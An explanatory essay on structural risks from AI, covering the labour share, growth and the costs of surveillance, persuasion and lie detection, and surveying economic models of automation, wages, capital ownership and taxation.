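# How AI could change labour's share of income, economic growth, and the cost of surveillance, persuasion and lie detection

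## What structural risks are and which five quantities are at issue

A structural risk of artificial intelligence (AI) is one that arises from how the technology changes incentives, costs and power, even if the systems work as intended and nobody means harm. People who study AI policy distinguish it from two older categories: accident risks, in which an AI system behaves in ways its makers or users did not intend, and misuse risks, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Much of the worry about structural risk concerns five quantities that economies and political systems depend on: workers' share of income, the rate of economic growth, and the costs of watching people, persuading them and telling whether they lie.

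Suppose an insurance company buys an AI system that settles claims accurately for a tenth of what its clerks cost. The company lets most of the clerks go, with notice and severance pay. Other insurers do the same, and customers get their money sooner. Some years later, the remaining clerks ask for a raise. In the past, a strike would have left claims piling up within days, but now the software would keep settling them. The clerks have lost the leverage their labour gave them, even though nobody broke a law or wished them ill and no software failed. If this happens in most occupations, the loss reaches politics, because governments too have had to bargain with people who could withhold their work, taxes or military service.

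### Why accident and misuse miss part of the risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) to cover cases of this kind. They argue that the two older categories both direct attention to the last step before a harm, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. People then think of remedies that act on that step, such as ethics guidelines for engineers, bans on obviously dangerous products and punishment for culprits. Often the chain of causes is much longer, and a policymaker could have stepped in much earlier.

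Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the First World War. European armies mobilised by rail, and the interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions. The trains ran exactly as their builders intended, yet on one prominent reading this pressure helped turn defensive moves and uncertainty into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example shows little more than that such an outcome is possible.

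The three ways of thinking differ over what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Someone worried about misuse asks how to change a malicious person's motives or access, and someone worried about accidents asks how to make an engineer more careful or competent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would stay about the same no matter which single agent behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set it off. The insurers' case clearly fits this assumption. If one of them had kept its clerks, its costs would have stayed above its competitors', and clerks across the industry would have been hardly better off.

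The influence runs in two directions. In one, existing incentives shape what people do with AI. Early in 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed brittle vision software, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More careful engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to whole organisations. It looks for common mechanisms behind the Challenger shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear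 accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argues that AI developers face the same mechanisms however capable their systems become. Because all three cases ended in disaster, they cannot show how often the same pressures end harmlessly, so the argument is better support for a warning than for an estimate of how likely disaster is.

In the other direction, AI changes the incentives themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence. A state that can strike back after a nuclear attack has less reason to fear one. If AI made it easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, governments could lose confidence in their ability to strike back, and in a crisis even a government with defensive aims would feel pressure to escalate early. Any war that followed might not involve AI systems. They place two economic and social effects in the same category: AI may make it more attractive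 to substitute capital for labour, and it may make personal data easier to collect, distribute and sell.

The five quantities belong mainly to this second direction, though the two are hard to separate. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, sorts structural risks in a similar way and admits that doing so is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. Kilian also puts feedback loops in their own category because they can be especially dangerous in driving escalation. The insurers are in such a loop. Competition pushes each insurer to adopt the software, adoption lowers costs, and lower costs intensify competition.

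### From a falling labour share to durable authoritarianism

Dafoe's *AI Governance*, the first chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, builds on work from 2020 and connects most of the five quantities in a single account. The chapter sorts the extreme risks of AI into four clusters, one of which is titled "Inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism".

A smaller share of income for workers, along with labour markets in which a few stars take most of the rewards, could weaken labour and the relative equality on which democracy depends. AI that filters what people read and hear could leave them more polarised and easier to manipulate. These shocks could destabilise the social order and create an opportunity for radical alternatives. If a totalitarian government then came to power, it could use ubiquitous surveillance, social manipulation, "enhanced lie detection" and autonomous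 weapons to strengthen its hold on power.

Dafoe mentions lie detection only that once, but another passage in the chapter suggests what effect it would have. Whether a plot against a government succeeds often depends on when the incumbent learns of it. With cheap surveillance, a ruler can learn who met whom, and with a reliable lie detector, the ruler could also learn what they intended. Officers can object to an order to shoot civilians, and autonomous weapons would remove that check too.

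Dafoe suggests that technology may have been good to ordinary people over the past two centuries because industrial machinery made human labour more productive and states came to depend on an educated, free and supportive citizenry for their wealth and power. AI could end that trend if it replaces human labour more than it assists it, and if governments need their citizens' support less. The farming revolution was also a major technological change, and it did not obviously improve people's lives.

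Each link in this chain is a conjecture, and Dafoe asks readers to treat the chapter's theoretical claims as hypotheses. The chapter also gives examples that point the other way. Information is easy to copy, so a billionaire and a median earner use largely the same films, books and navigation apps. The telegraph tightened central control over ambassadors and ship captains, but the printing press and modern encryption loosened control elsewhere. Dafoe thinks it is too early to say whether AI will strengthen or weaken the state. He reports that economists overwhelmingly expect AI to create enough benefits to make everyone better off, though this doesn't settle whether everyone will receive them.

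### The five quantities

The labour share is the percentage of output or income paid to workers as wages and benefits; the rest goes to owners of capital. Economists calculate it from the national accounts by dividing employees' pay by total income, but they must also decide how to split the earnings of the self-employed, who are both workers and owners. Workers' pay can rise even as their share falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60. AI doubles output to 200, and the labour share falls from 60% to 40%. Workers now receive 80, a third more than before, while owners' income triples from 40 to 120. A falling share could do harm by shifting income, and political influence with it, to the people who own the machines. It could also accompany a good outcome if machines take over dull or dangerous work and output rises enough to leave workers better off, as in this example.

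Dafoe points out that the same question, whether AI replaces human thinking or assists it, bears on growth as well as on the labour share, "as capital can grow itself". Machines can help build more machines, whereas a new worker takes twenty years to raise. The growth rate is the yearly percentage increase in an economy's real output. Statisticians add up what an economy produces, mostly at market prices, and correct for inflation. Free digital services mostly escape this count, although Dafoe thinks they may plausibly be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to a person with a smartphone. Small differences in the rate compound: an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 20% doubles in under four. Growth that fast could do harm by leaving courts, schools and legislatures too little time to adapt. It could also do a great deal of good, since income per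 person goes together with longer lives, literacy and life satisfaction, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, note in a paper from Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, often means AI able to do all economically valuable work that people do. The paper works with a narrower standard: a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.)

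No office publishes a data series for the other three quantities. The cost of surveillance is what an authority or company pays to watch a person for a given time or to go through a given amount of data. Researchers have to estimate it from contracts, budgets and staff numbers. Dafoe's example of a pedestrian square shows how AI can reduce this cost. A camera could film the square decades ago, but somebody had to watch the footage. AI can turn the footage into a searchable record of who was there, when, and what they were doing. Cheap surveillance could let a government follow everyone, so that its opponents can no longer organise unnoticed, but it could also help the police find a missing child or an environmental agency monitor a forest.

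The cost of persuasion is the cost of changing one person's opinion or behaviour. To measure it, an experimenter can randomly assign some people to receive a message and others to receive none, compare their views afterwards, and divide the cost of a contact by the share of people it moved. In a hypothetical case where a chatbot conversation costs ten cents and changes one mind in fifty, each changed mind costs five dollars. The result depends on how long the change lasts and whether people would have chosen to have the conversation. A lower cost could let anyone with money or a grudge push false claims on millions of people, but it could equally let a clinic or a poorly funded candidate get true and useful messages across.

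A lie-detection test's errors matter more than its price. Experimenters have some people lie and others tell the truth, then count how often a judge or a machine is right. If half of the statements are lies, guessing gives 50%. Outside the laboratory, the result also depends on the base rate, or how common lying is in the group being tested. Where liars are rare, most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate test will be honest. Cheap lie detection could do harm by letting a ruler screen every official for disloyalty, and even an inaccurate test could serve that purpose if people feared it. A reliable test could clear innocent suspects, and it might help rival governments confirm each other's promises without exposing military secrets. Dafoe counts this trade-off between openness and security as a core obstacle to arms agreements.

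### Three cases that test the categories

A firm replacing its staff with AI software is a good example of a structural risk. The software works and the firm wants lower costs, so there is no accident or misuse, and one firm's restraint would change little. The firm knows that its own employees will lose their jobs, but the weaker position of workers in general is a by-product of thousands of such decisions that no one chooses as a goal.

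A government's purchase of cheap surveillance is harder to classify. If the software picks out the wrong face and the police arrest an innocent person, that is an accident. If ministers use the system to hunt journalists, most people would call it misuse, but Shah and colleagues define misuse as use that goes against the developer's intent, which excludes a system the vendor built for that purpose. They list unprecedented surveillance and lasting dictatorship under structural risks instead. The harm can also develop slowly. Suppose a city installs cameras against burglary with the courts' approval, and ten years later a different sort of government inherits them. The cameras make repression cheaper for that government, even though the original buyers meant no harm.

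A campaign that uses chatbots can involve accidents, misuse and structural risk. It is an accident if a bot invents a quotation unprompted, and misuse if the campaign instructs it to tell the other side's voters the wrong polling date. Shah and colleagues classify persuasion under misuse, with "bad actors" in mind. But the structural label fits best if bots patiently make honest arguments to every voter in the country. No one has misused the technology in that case, but no single campaign can stop using it without falling behind its rivals, and elections may come to depend on who can pay for the most computing capacity.

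### A category or a way of looking

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argue that structure is primarily a perspective and that there is no fixed list of structural risks. Taking this perspective means examining how incentives make people, even competent and well-meaning ones, more likely to act in ways that lead to harm. People can apply it to any risk, including an accident such as the Uber crash or a misuse such as mass-produced misinformation, so the question "what proportion of AI risk is structural?" has no good answer. Clarke and Whittlestone would instead ask how much changing people's incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures.

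The essay still keeps two loose groupings, matching the two directions of 2019: AI risks with structural causes, and risks that AI partly causes but that are not really about AI. Erosion of privacy through cheaper surveillance is one of its examples of the second. In the comments below the essay, one of its authors later doubted that even this much abstraction was worth having, and preferred to say that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often all three together.

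Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, criticises the older division of existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse. (Existential risk, or "x-risk", is the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss.) Krueger argues that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and released the system, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted the disaster, but hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, while many people will accept some risk of doing so for a large personal benefit. The usual definitions lend this complaint some support. For instance, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) traces accident risks to "some glitch, fault, or oversight", which describes an unnoticed defect better than a safety feature that engineers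 deliberately disabled.

Several readers objected to Krueger's reading of "accident". Steven Byrnes pointed out that a presidential commission used the word for Three Mile Island and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah suggested that "structural" is the label that lets people off, because it sounds as though no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but answered that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them towards less care. Byrnes did come to agree with Krueger that "accident" and "misuse" don't cover every case. For example, neither word describes what happened if two countries at war each order their AI systems to win and the fighting kills everyone.

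Krueger also thinks that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's essay as a primer. But the essay rules out claims about what proportion of risk is structural. A weaker version of Krueger's claim is still tenable, which is that incentives are an important part of the cause of most existential risks from AI.

Rohin Shah and colleagues treat structural risk as one of four areas of risk, alongside misuse, misalignment (the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent) and mistakes (it does harm without knowing). Their summary defines structural risks as harms from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented these harms, which is the same test as in 2019. Later in the paper, they define structural risks as harms that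 no human or AI intends, with causes spread over so long a period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them.

The later definition does not fit the five quantities well. A dictator who buys surveillance intends the repression, so the clause about intent would exclude a case that the paper lists. The clause about time is even more doubtful. Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will speed up its own development in a runaway loop that leaves "very little calendar time" to react. The labour share might then fall in a few years, and legislatures that took decades to regulate factories would not have plenty of time. The definition in the summary covers both cases. Shah and colleagues never meant the four areas as a strict classification. They group risks by the kind of remedy that might work, and expect many real cases to be mixtures.

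### What follows for remedies

A developer can retrain a model that gives wrong answers and block a user who asks for help with a crime. But the insurers' software gives correct output, so there is nothing to repair, and if one developer refused to sell it, another would sell it instead. This is why Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical programme, saying that these risks often require new norms or institutions. Technical work can still support those measures. For example, a law requiring campaign chatbots to name their sponsor would work only to the extent that developers could make their models obey it.

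Within a country, Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to legislatures, agencies and courts, which can change the rules for all competitors at once. They think the biggest obstacle is that regulators lack money and competence. No such authority exists between countries, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe take some encouragement from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, under which rivals restrained themselves, at least for a while. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) adds that rules are harder to write and enforce when responsibility is spread over many parties.

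Dafoe suggests asking how far any new problem lies from an existing institution that is competent and legitimate. Self-driving cars lie close to traffic safety agencies. The labour share isn't close to any single institution, because taxes, union law, competition policy and social insurance belong to different bodies, and voters disagree about what the share should be. Surveillance is harder still, because the state that must set limits on it also uses it. The US Congress legislated on domestic surveillance only after Edward Snowden's leaks made the secret programmes public.

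### Kinds of evidence

Whether any of these remedies is needed depends on how far the five quantities move and what happens when they do. Formal models can show which assumptions produce a falling labour share or very fast growth, but not whether those assumptions hold. Experiments measure persuasion and lie detection among their participants over days or weeks. Official statistics and procurement records describe real economies and governments, but they appear with a delay and don't separate AI's effects from those of other causes. Past technologies provide the only complete examples of how a machine can change the political order, and there are few of them. Forecasts cover the years that matter most but rest on judgement. The claim that cheaper software will leave citizens with less power involves several steps that need different kinds of evidence, so support for one step does not establish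 the next.

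## Economic models of the labour share

To model how income is divided between workers and owners, economists start with a production function, a formula for how much an economy produces with given amounts of labour and capital. They then assume that firms compete, so each firm hires until one more worker would add only as much output as that worker costs, and buys machines on the same principle. The wage therefore equals labour's marginal product, which is how much output would fall if one worker left. The labour share is this wage times the number of workers, divided by output. Most of the models also assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. Wages and payments to capital then add up to all of output.

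Unions, laws and employers' market power also affect pay, so the competitive rule is a simplification. It is useful because it leaves only technology and the amounts of capital and labour to explain any change in the labour share.

Under this rule, pay depends on scarcity. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, points out that land was the scarce input before the Industrial Revolution, and the population grew until wages were barely enough to live on. Since then labour has been scarce, because the supply of machines grows faster than the population, and output and wages in advanced countries have grown about 20-fold. The worry is that AI could end this scarcity of labour.

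### Machines that need workers and machines that replace them

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use hammers to explain what happens as capital accumulates. Each hammer needs someone to swing it, so as hammers become plentiful, an extra one is less useful and each worker becomes more valuable. The hammer owners' total income rises only if the number of hammers grows faster than the income from each one falls.

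The elasticity of substitution measures how much firms change their mix of machines and workers when relative costs change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 8% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.8. When the elasticity is below 1, adding machines per worker lowers the return on each machine so much that their owners' share of income falls, whereas above 1 the owners' share rises.

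The standard formula holds this elasticity, σ, constant. If capital per worker grows by a factor x, the ratio of owners' income to workers' income is multiplied by x^((σ−1)/σ). If labour starts with 60% of income, the ratio is 40 to 60, or 0.67. If capital per worker then rises tenfold, an elasticity of 0.8 gives an exponent of −0.25, so the ratio falls to 0.37 and labour's share rises to 73%. An elasticity of 1.25 gives an exponent of 0.2, so the ratio rises to 1.06 and labour's share falls to 49%.

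| Elasticity | Labour share afterwards | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 73% | 2.2 times as high | 2.6 times as high |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 times as high | 2.5 times as high |
| 1.25 | 49% | 2.9 times as high | 2.3 times as high |

Wages more than double in every row, including the one where labour's share drops below half. Each worker has ten times as much equipment and produces more with it.

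Most evidence puts the elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour. That finding was very robust, at least for the United States. But the studies covered the years up to 2017, when machines needed people to run them. An AI system that could run the other machines would change the formula itself, and explaining how requires looking at the separate tasks that make up production.

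### Losing tasks and gaining new ones

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the best-known model of this kind in 2018. In their model, output comes from many tasks. People can do all of them, machines can do some, and automation adds to the tasks machines can do.

Suppose an economy spends the same amount on each of a hundred tasks, and people do sixty of them. Labour's share of income is then 60%. If engineers automate ten more tasks, the share falls to 50%, and the same number of workers must compete for work in the remaining fifty tasks. Economists call this the displacement effect. Automation also raises output, because firms adopt machines that cut costs. This is the productivity effect. In this example, wages rise only if output rises by more than 20%, because 50% of 120 equals 60% of 100.

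Acemoglu and Restrepo added a third force: innovation also creates new tasks, which at first only people can do. If ten of these replace ten obsolete automated tasks, labour's share returns to 60%. Labour's share therefore stays steady when new tasks appear about as fast as old ones are automated. This has more or less happened so far, but the model doesn't guarantee that it will continue.

AI could stop new tasks from restoring labour's share. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into much smaller pieces than job descriptions do. Writing prompts for AI systems is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did long before. At this level innovation only recombines old pieces, so if AI could do all the pieces, it could do a new job as soon as somebody thought of it.

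### Restrepo's economy after AGI

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) takes the task model to this limit by making two assumptions. The first is that somebody develops AGI, defined as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute (computing capacity, including the energy and machinery that physical work requires). The second is that compute grows without limit, although at any one time it is finite and may not be enough to use that knowledge everywhere.

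Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can keep growing only when the amount of that work also keeps growing or its price rises without limit. Plausible examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics and science. Models of growth depend on similar weak links. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

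Firms eventually automate all the bottlenecks. If only people repaired power lines, the price of repairs would rise without limit as compute grew in the rest of the economy and the number of repairers stayed the same. But by the first premise, a finite amount of compute can repair power lines, so firms switch to compute once the repairers cost more. Some supplementary work can stay with people indefinitely because its price never rises above the cost of the compute needed to do it.

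Once compute does part of every bottleneck task, each worker has an exact equivalent in compute. Suppose an accountant does work that would otherwise take five units. Hiring the accountant frees five units for use elsewhere, so one more accountant is worth the same to the economy as five more units of compute. Add up all workers in this way and call the total H. If compute is Q and each unit of it yields an output of A, total output is

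Y = A × (Q + H)

plus a limited amount from whatever supplementary work AI has left to people. In today's economy labour and capital multiply each other, and a new machine makes the worker beside it more productive. In this formula they merely add up. A new data centre increases output and does nothing for the accountant.

The accountant's wage is therefore 5A, the value of the compute that would do the same work. Employers would use a computer rather than pay more, and competition between them keeps the wage from falling lower. People in supplementary jobs that have not been automated earn less than the value of the compute that could replace them, since otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable too.

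If all work is a bottleneck, labour's share is H / (Q + H), which tends to zero because compute (Q) grows without limit while human work (H) doesn't. For example, if A is 1 and H is 100, output is 200 when compute equals all human work, and labour's share is 50%. When compute is nine times human work, output is 1,000 and the share is 10%. At 99 times, output is 10,000 and the share is 1%. Total wages are 100 in all three cases.

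Restrepo estimates that one human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and puts the total for all the world's computers at about 10²¹, on a 2023 estimate. Even at the lowest figure, eight billion brains perform about 8,000 times as many operations a second as the computers. Computing capacity has grown since then, but if operations per second are a fair measure, a very small labour share requires much more hardware as well as AGI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, mistakenly gives Restrepo's upper estimate for a single brain, 10¹⁸, as the total for all human brains, which would mean that computers overtook humanity long ago.

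### A smaller share of a larger output

Restrepo also argues that total wages after AGI are at least as high as in an economy without any computing. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone where AGI is banned. They could produce exactly what such a group produced in the economy without computing. Competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move would raise total output, so the group must contribute at least that much where it is, and its pay equals its contribution.

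If AI became twice as efficient at everything, the accountant's wage would stay the same, because each unit of compute would produce twice as much but the accountant would do the work of half as many units. The wage would fall if AI improved faster at accounting than at other work. If AI also does scientific research, better technology raises the output of both people and computers, so wages rise, though more slowly than total output.

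Other task models also allow pay and the labour share to move separately. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) simulated one across many settings. The labour share depended mostly on capital per worker, while wages rose with the stock of knowledge.

These results are about workers as a group, and particular occupations can do much worse. Restrepo describes two paths to the AGI economy. If compute is scarce, firms automate each task only when it becomes worthwhile, workers move gradually to other tasks, and wages never jump. If compute is plentiful but firms don't yet know how to automate some tasks, the change is abrupt. People whose work can't yet be automated earn large premiums until a new system does the last task that only they could do, and their pay then drops to the cost of the compute needed to do the same work.

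### Objections to a vanishing share

Many economists first respond by citing comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still employs one, because each hour of typing would take an hour away from surgery. By the same reasoning, people should always have work to do, however capable AI becomes.

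Restrepo agrees that people will keep jobs at positive wages. An accountant stays employed because compute used for accounting can't do other work at the same time. But comparative advantage doesn't stop the labour share from falling. If people and AI each specialised completely, the human part of the economy would stay the same size while the rest expanded, and any bottleneck in the human part would stop growth. In Restrepo's model, AI is instead like a very large country trading with a small one, where the large country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

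*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a formal response to Restrepo's chapter, raises a harder problem, which is that people sometimes pay for something because a human did it. It is hard to imagine any amount of compute replacing athletes, since spectators come for the struggle and achievement. Restrepo answers that quantity can make up for what AI lacks. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if an AI one knew them perfectly and never tired, or keep a sick child from a better AI doctor for the sake of the human touch. His argument is more convincing for medicine than for sport.

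Thompson and colleagues concede that human athletes wouldn't hold back growth, since the economy can expand as long as AI does enough other things. They could matter more for the labour share. If people always spent a fifth of their income on things that only other people could make, labour would keep about a fifth of income however much compute there was. Thompson and colleagues note that as people get richer, they spend more of their money on healthcare, entertainment and education, where human contact arguably matters a lot. But we can't tell from past spending how much of this increase reflects a preference for human contact, because until recently there was no machine alternative.

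They also doubt that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A shortage of rare earth metals, for instance, might limit output. Restrepo admits that the argument about the AGI-free zone then fails, because its inhabitants would have to compete with the AGI economy for materials. The combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but wages alone might not.

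The premise that compute grows without limit may also be wrong. Thompson and colleagues report that microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. If compute levelled off at nine times all human work, labour's share would stop falling at 10%.

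### How wages could collapse

Thompson and colleagues are much less certain than Restrepo that workers will gain. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that had no computing at all, but people today already live with partial automation and might lose out as the remaining work is automated. Korinek and Suh model how this could happen.

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much compute they require. Machines can do every task below a frontier that rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so automation makes workers more valuable at first, because machines do the simple tasks and people concentrate on the rest. But eventually there are too few tasks that only people can do to occupy everybody. Some workers then have to compete with machines, and since all workers in the model are alike, everyone's wage falls to the cost of using a machine instead.

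The turning point depends on how much capital there is. It comes when machines can do half of all tasks if effective capital equals labour, and ten elevenths (91%) if there is ten times as much capital as labour. In one example with ten times as much capital, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, but have lost about 85% of their value by the time machines can do 91%, so pay could keep rising until shortly before it collapses.

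In this model, wages never fall below what workers would earn with no machines. This floor is consistent with Restrepo's result, but workers who are used to earning much more can still lose most of their pay. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the starting wage is 1.4 and the floor is 0.5, so workers end up with a little over a third of their original pay even as output keeps growing.

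The simulations cover four scenarios. In "business as usual", about 1% of the tasks that only people can do pass to machines each year, and wages and output both grow at around 2% a year. In the second scenario, machines can do every task within 20 years, and wages rise a little before collapsing. In the third, this takes five years, and wages collapse after about three. In the fourth, a burst of automation pushes wages down to the floor, but there are some tasks machines still can't do. As savers keep investing in more machines, labour becomes scarce again, and wages begin to recover around the ninth year.

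So the outcome depends on whether automation advances faster than capital accumulates. With the same values, and if machines can never do some tasks, wages grow in the long run as long as the number of human-only tasks shrinks by less than 18% a year. A scarce natural resource makes the outlook much worse. When Korinek and Suh assume that minerals earn a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Societies could also reserve some jobs, such as priest or judge, for people, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep labour scarce.

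The scenarios aren't forecasts. Their 5- and 20-year timelines come from a remark the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, and the model leaves out most of what slows firms down. The model does show that wages can fall long before machines can do everything.

### Who owns the capital

If most income goes to capital, what a household receives depends mostly on what it owns. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was below 1, so accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages, which limited inequality. They think this limit will disappear once AI and robots can replace labour, and that Piketty will then probably be right.

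Ownership is already very unequal. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares held by households, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. These poorer households hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house in Kansas City contributes nothing to an automated economy. Ordinary savers also find it hard to invest in young AI companies, because many are private. The share of US corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

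Restrepo's formula gives a rough estimate of how much income the poorer half of people would receive. Suppose that people own compute in the same proportions as they now own company shares, and that wages are equal, which overstates the poorer half's income. When compute matches all human work, the poorer half receives 51 out of a total income of 200, or about a quarter. When compute is 99 times human work, it receives 149 out of 10,000, so its share falls to 1.5% even though its income has nearly tripled.

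In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replies that a rising capital share need not reach 100%. It would do so only if capital grew forever, which requires returns that always cover depreciation and still give investors a reason to save. Rapid progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, new capital has to yield more than 33% a year, however much capital already exists. Albrecht thinks the capital share could just as well settle at 60% or 80%.

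This is also a good objection to Restrepo's second premise. (Albrecht is wrong, though, to say that labour would be worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. In Restrepo's formula, a worker still adds as much as the equivalent compute.) But the concern about ownership applies even if labour's share stays above zero. If capital took 80% of income, the poorer half would get about 11% on the same assumptions, compared with about 30% when capital takes 40%.

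### Taxing capital or spreading it

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They acknowledge that such a tax would discourage saving, which would drive growth. Capital could also leave a high-tax country more easily than it can now, since a fully automated factory needs no skilled workers nearby. At a return of 5% a year, an investor who puts only new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the high-tax one, compared with one year at a return of 100%.

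Albrecht thinks workers would end up paying the tax. Even if every country imposed it, people could respond by saving less. There would then be fewer machines, and the return on each would rise until savers earned as much after tax as they had demanded before it was imposed. Workers with fewer machines would produce less, so their wages would fall. Firms would give up more capital the more easily they could do without it.

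Whether this is right depends on the economy. If more equipment raises pay, as it does in all three rows of the table above, a tax that reduces the amount of equipment lowers pay. In Restrepo's limiting economy, the wage doesn't depend on the amount of compute, so the tax would slow growth but could not lower wages. The objection seems sound for the period Albrecht is writing about, the decades before labour's share gets near zero, but it is much weaker against a tax that begins after machines have taken over the bottleneck work.

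Studies of less extreme automation disagree on how heavily to tax machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that the American system taxes labour too heavily compared with capital and so encourages too much automation. They calculate that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by 4.02% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. Nakatani and Miyamoto's *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) models automation that displaces unskilled workers, and finds that the best tax on capital income is small and that the best tax on robots is zero in the main case. Even a gain of 0.78 points is far smaller than the falls in labour's share that Restrepo describes.

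Governments could instead tax consumption, natural resources or AI systems themselves. In January 2026 Trammell and Patel added that a flat consumption tax, paid back equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving, but it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming more concentrated. Land can't move abroad, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, which limits what a tax on them can raise. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect the best tax to change over time. At first, consumption taxes could replace taxes on wages. Later, if autonomous AI systems used a growing share of resources themselves, governments would have to tax those systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, and the right rate depends on how much people value the future relative to the present.

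The alternative is to change who owns the capital. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances, top up small ones, and make it easier for small investors to pool their savings and earn the same returns as large investors. In the example with 99 times as much compute as human work, doubling everyone's wages would add 50 to the poorer half's income of 149, while an equal claim on compute would raise that income to 5,000.

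That calculation assumes that people would keep producing as much compute if they shared its returns equally, and that legal ownership would still matter. The technology writer Ben Thompson questions the second assumption, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine AI powerful enough to do everything while property law stays the same. Thompson also expects people to find new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farm jobs disappeared. A reader who commented on Trammell and Patel's essay went further on ownership, arguing that in a fast transition AI systems would understand new forms of capital better than people do and would probably end up owning nearly all of it.

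## Economic models of faster growth

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years. At that rate, an economy doubles in 35 years. Models of what AI might do include growth rates of 13% and 30% a year, at which an economy would double in under six years and under three years, respectively.

Governments would struggle to update laws and treaties fast enough, because people need time to argue and vote. Over a four-year term, output rises by 8% at the familiar growth rate, by 63% at 13% annual growth, and almost triples at 30%. At 30%, a tax law that took three years to pass would apply to an economy more than twice the size of the one its drafters had studied.

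Fast growth also shifts power if some countries or firms grow faster than others. Suppose two countries start with equal economies and one grows at 2% a year. After ten years, the other's economy would be 2.8 times as large if it grew at 13% a year, and 11 times as large if it grew at 30%. If both spent the same percentage of output on their armies, their military spending would differ by the same ratio. The slower country would foresee this and might be tempted to act before it fell too far behind. Similarly, if the whole economy grew at 2% a year, a firm that produced 1% of its country's output and grew at 30% would produce 11% of it ten years later.

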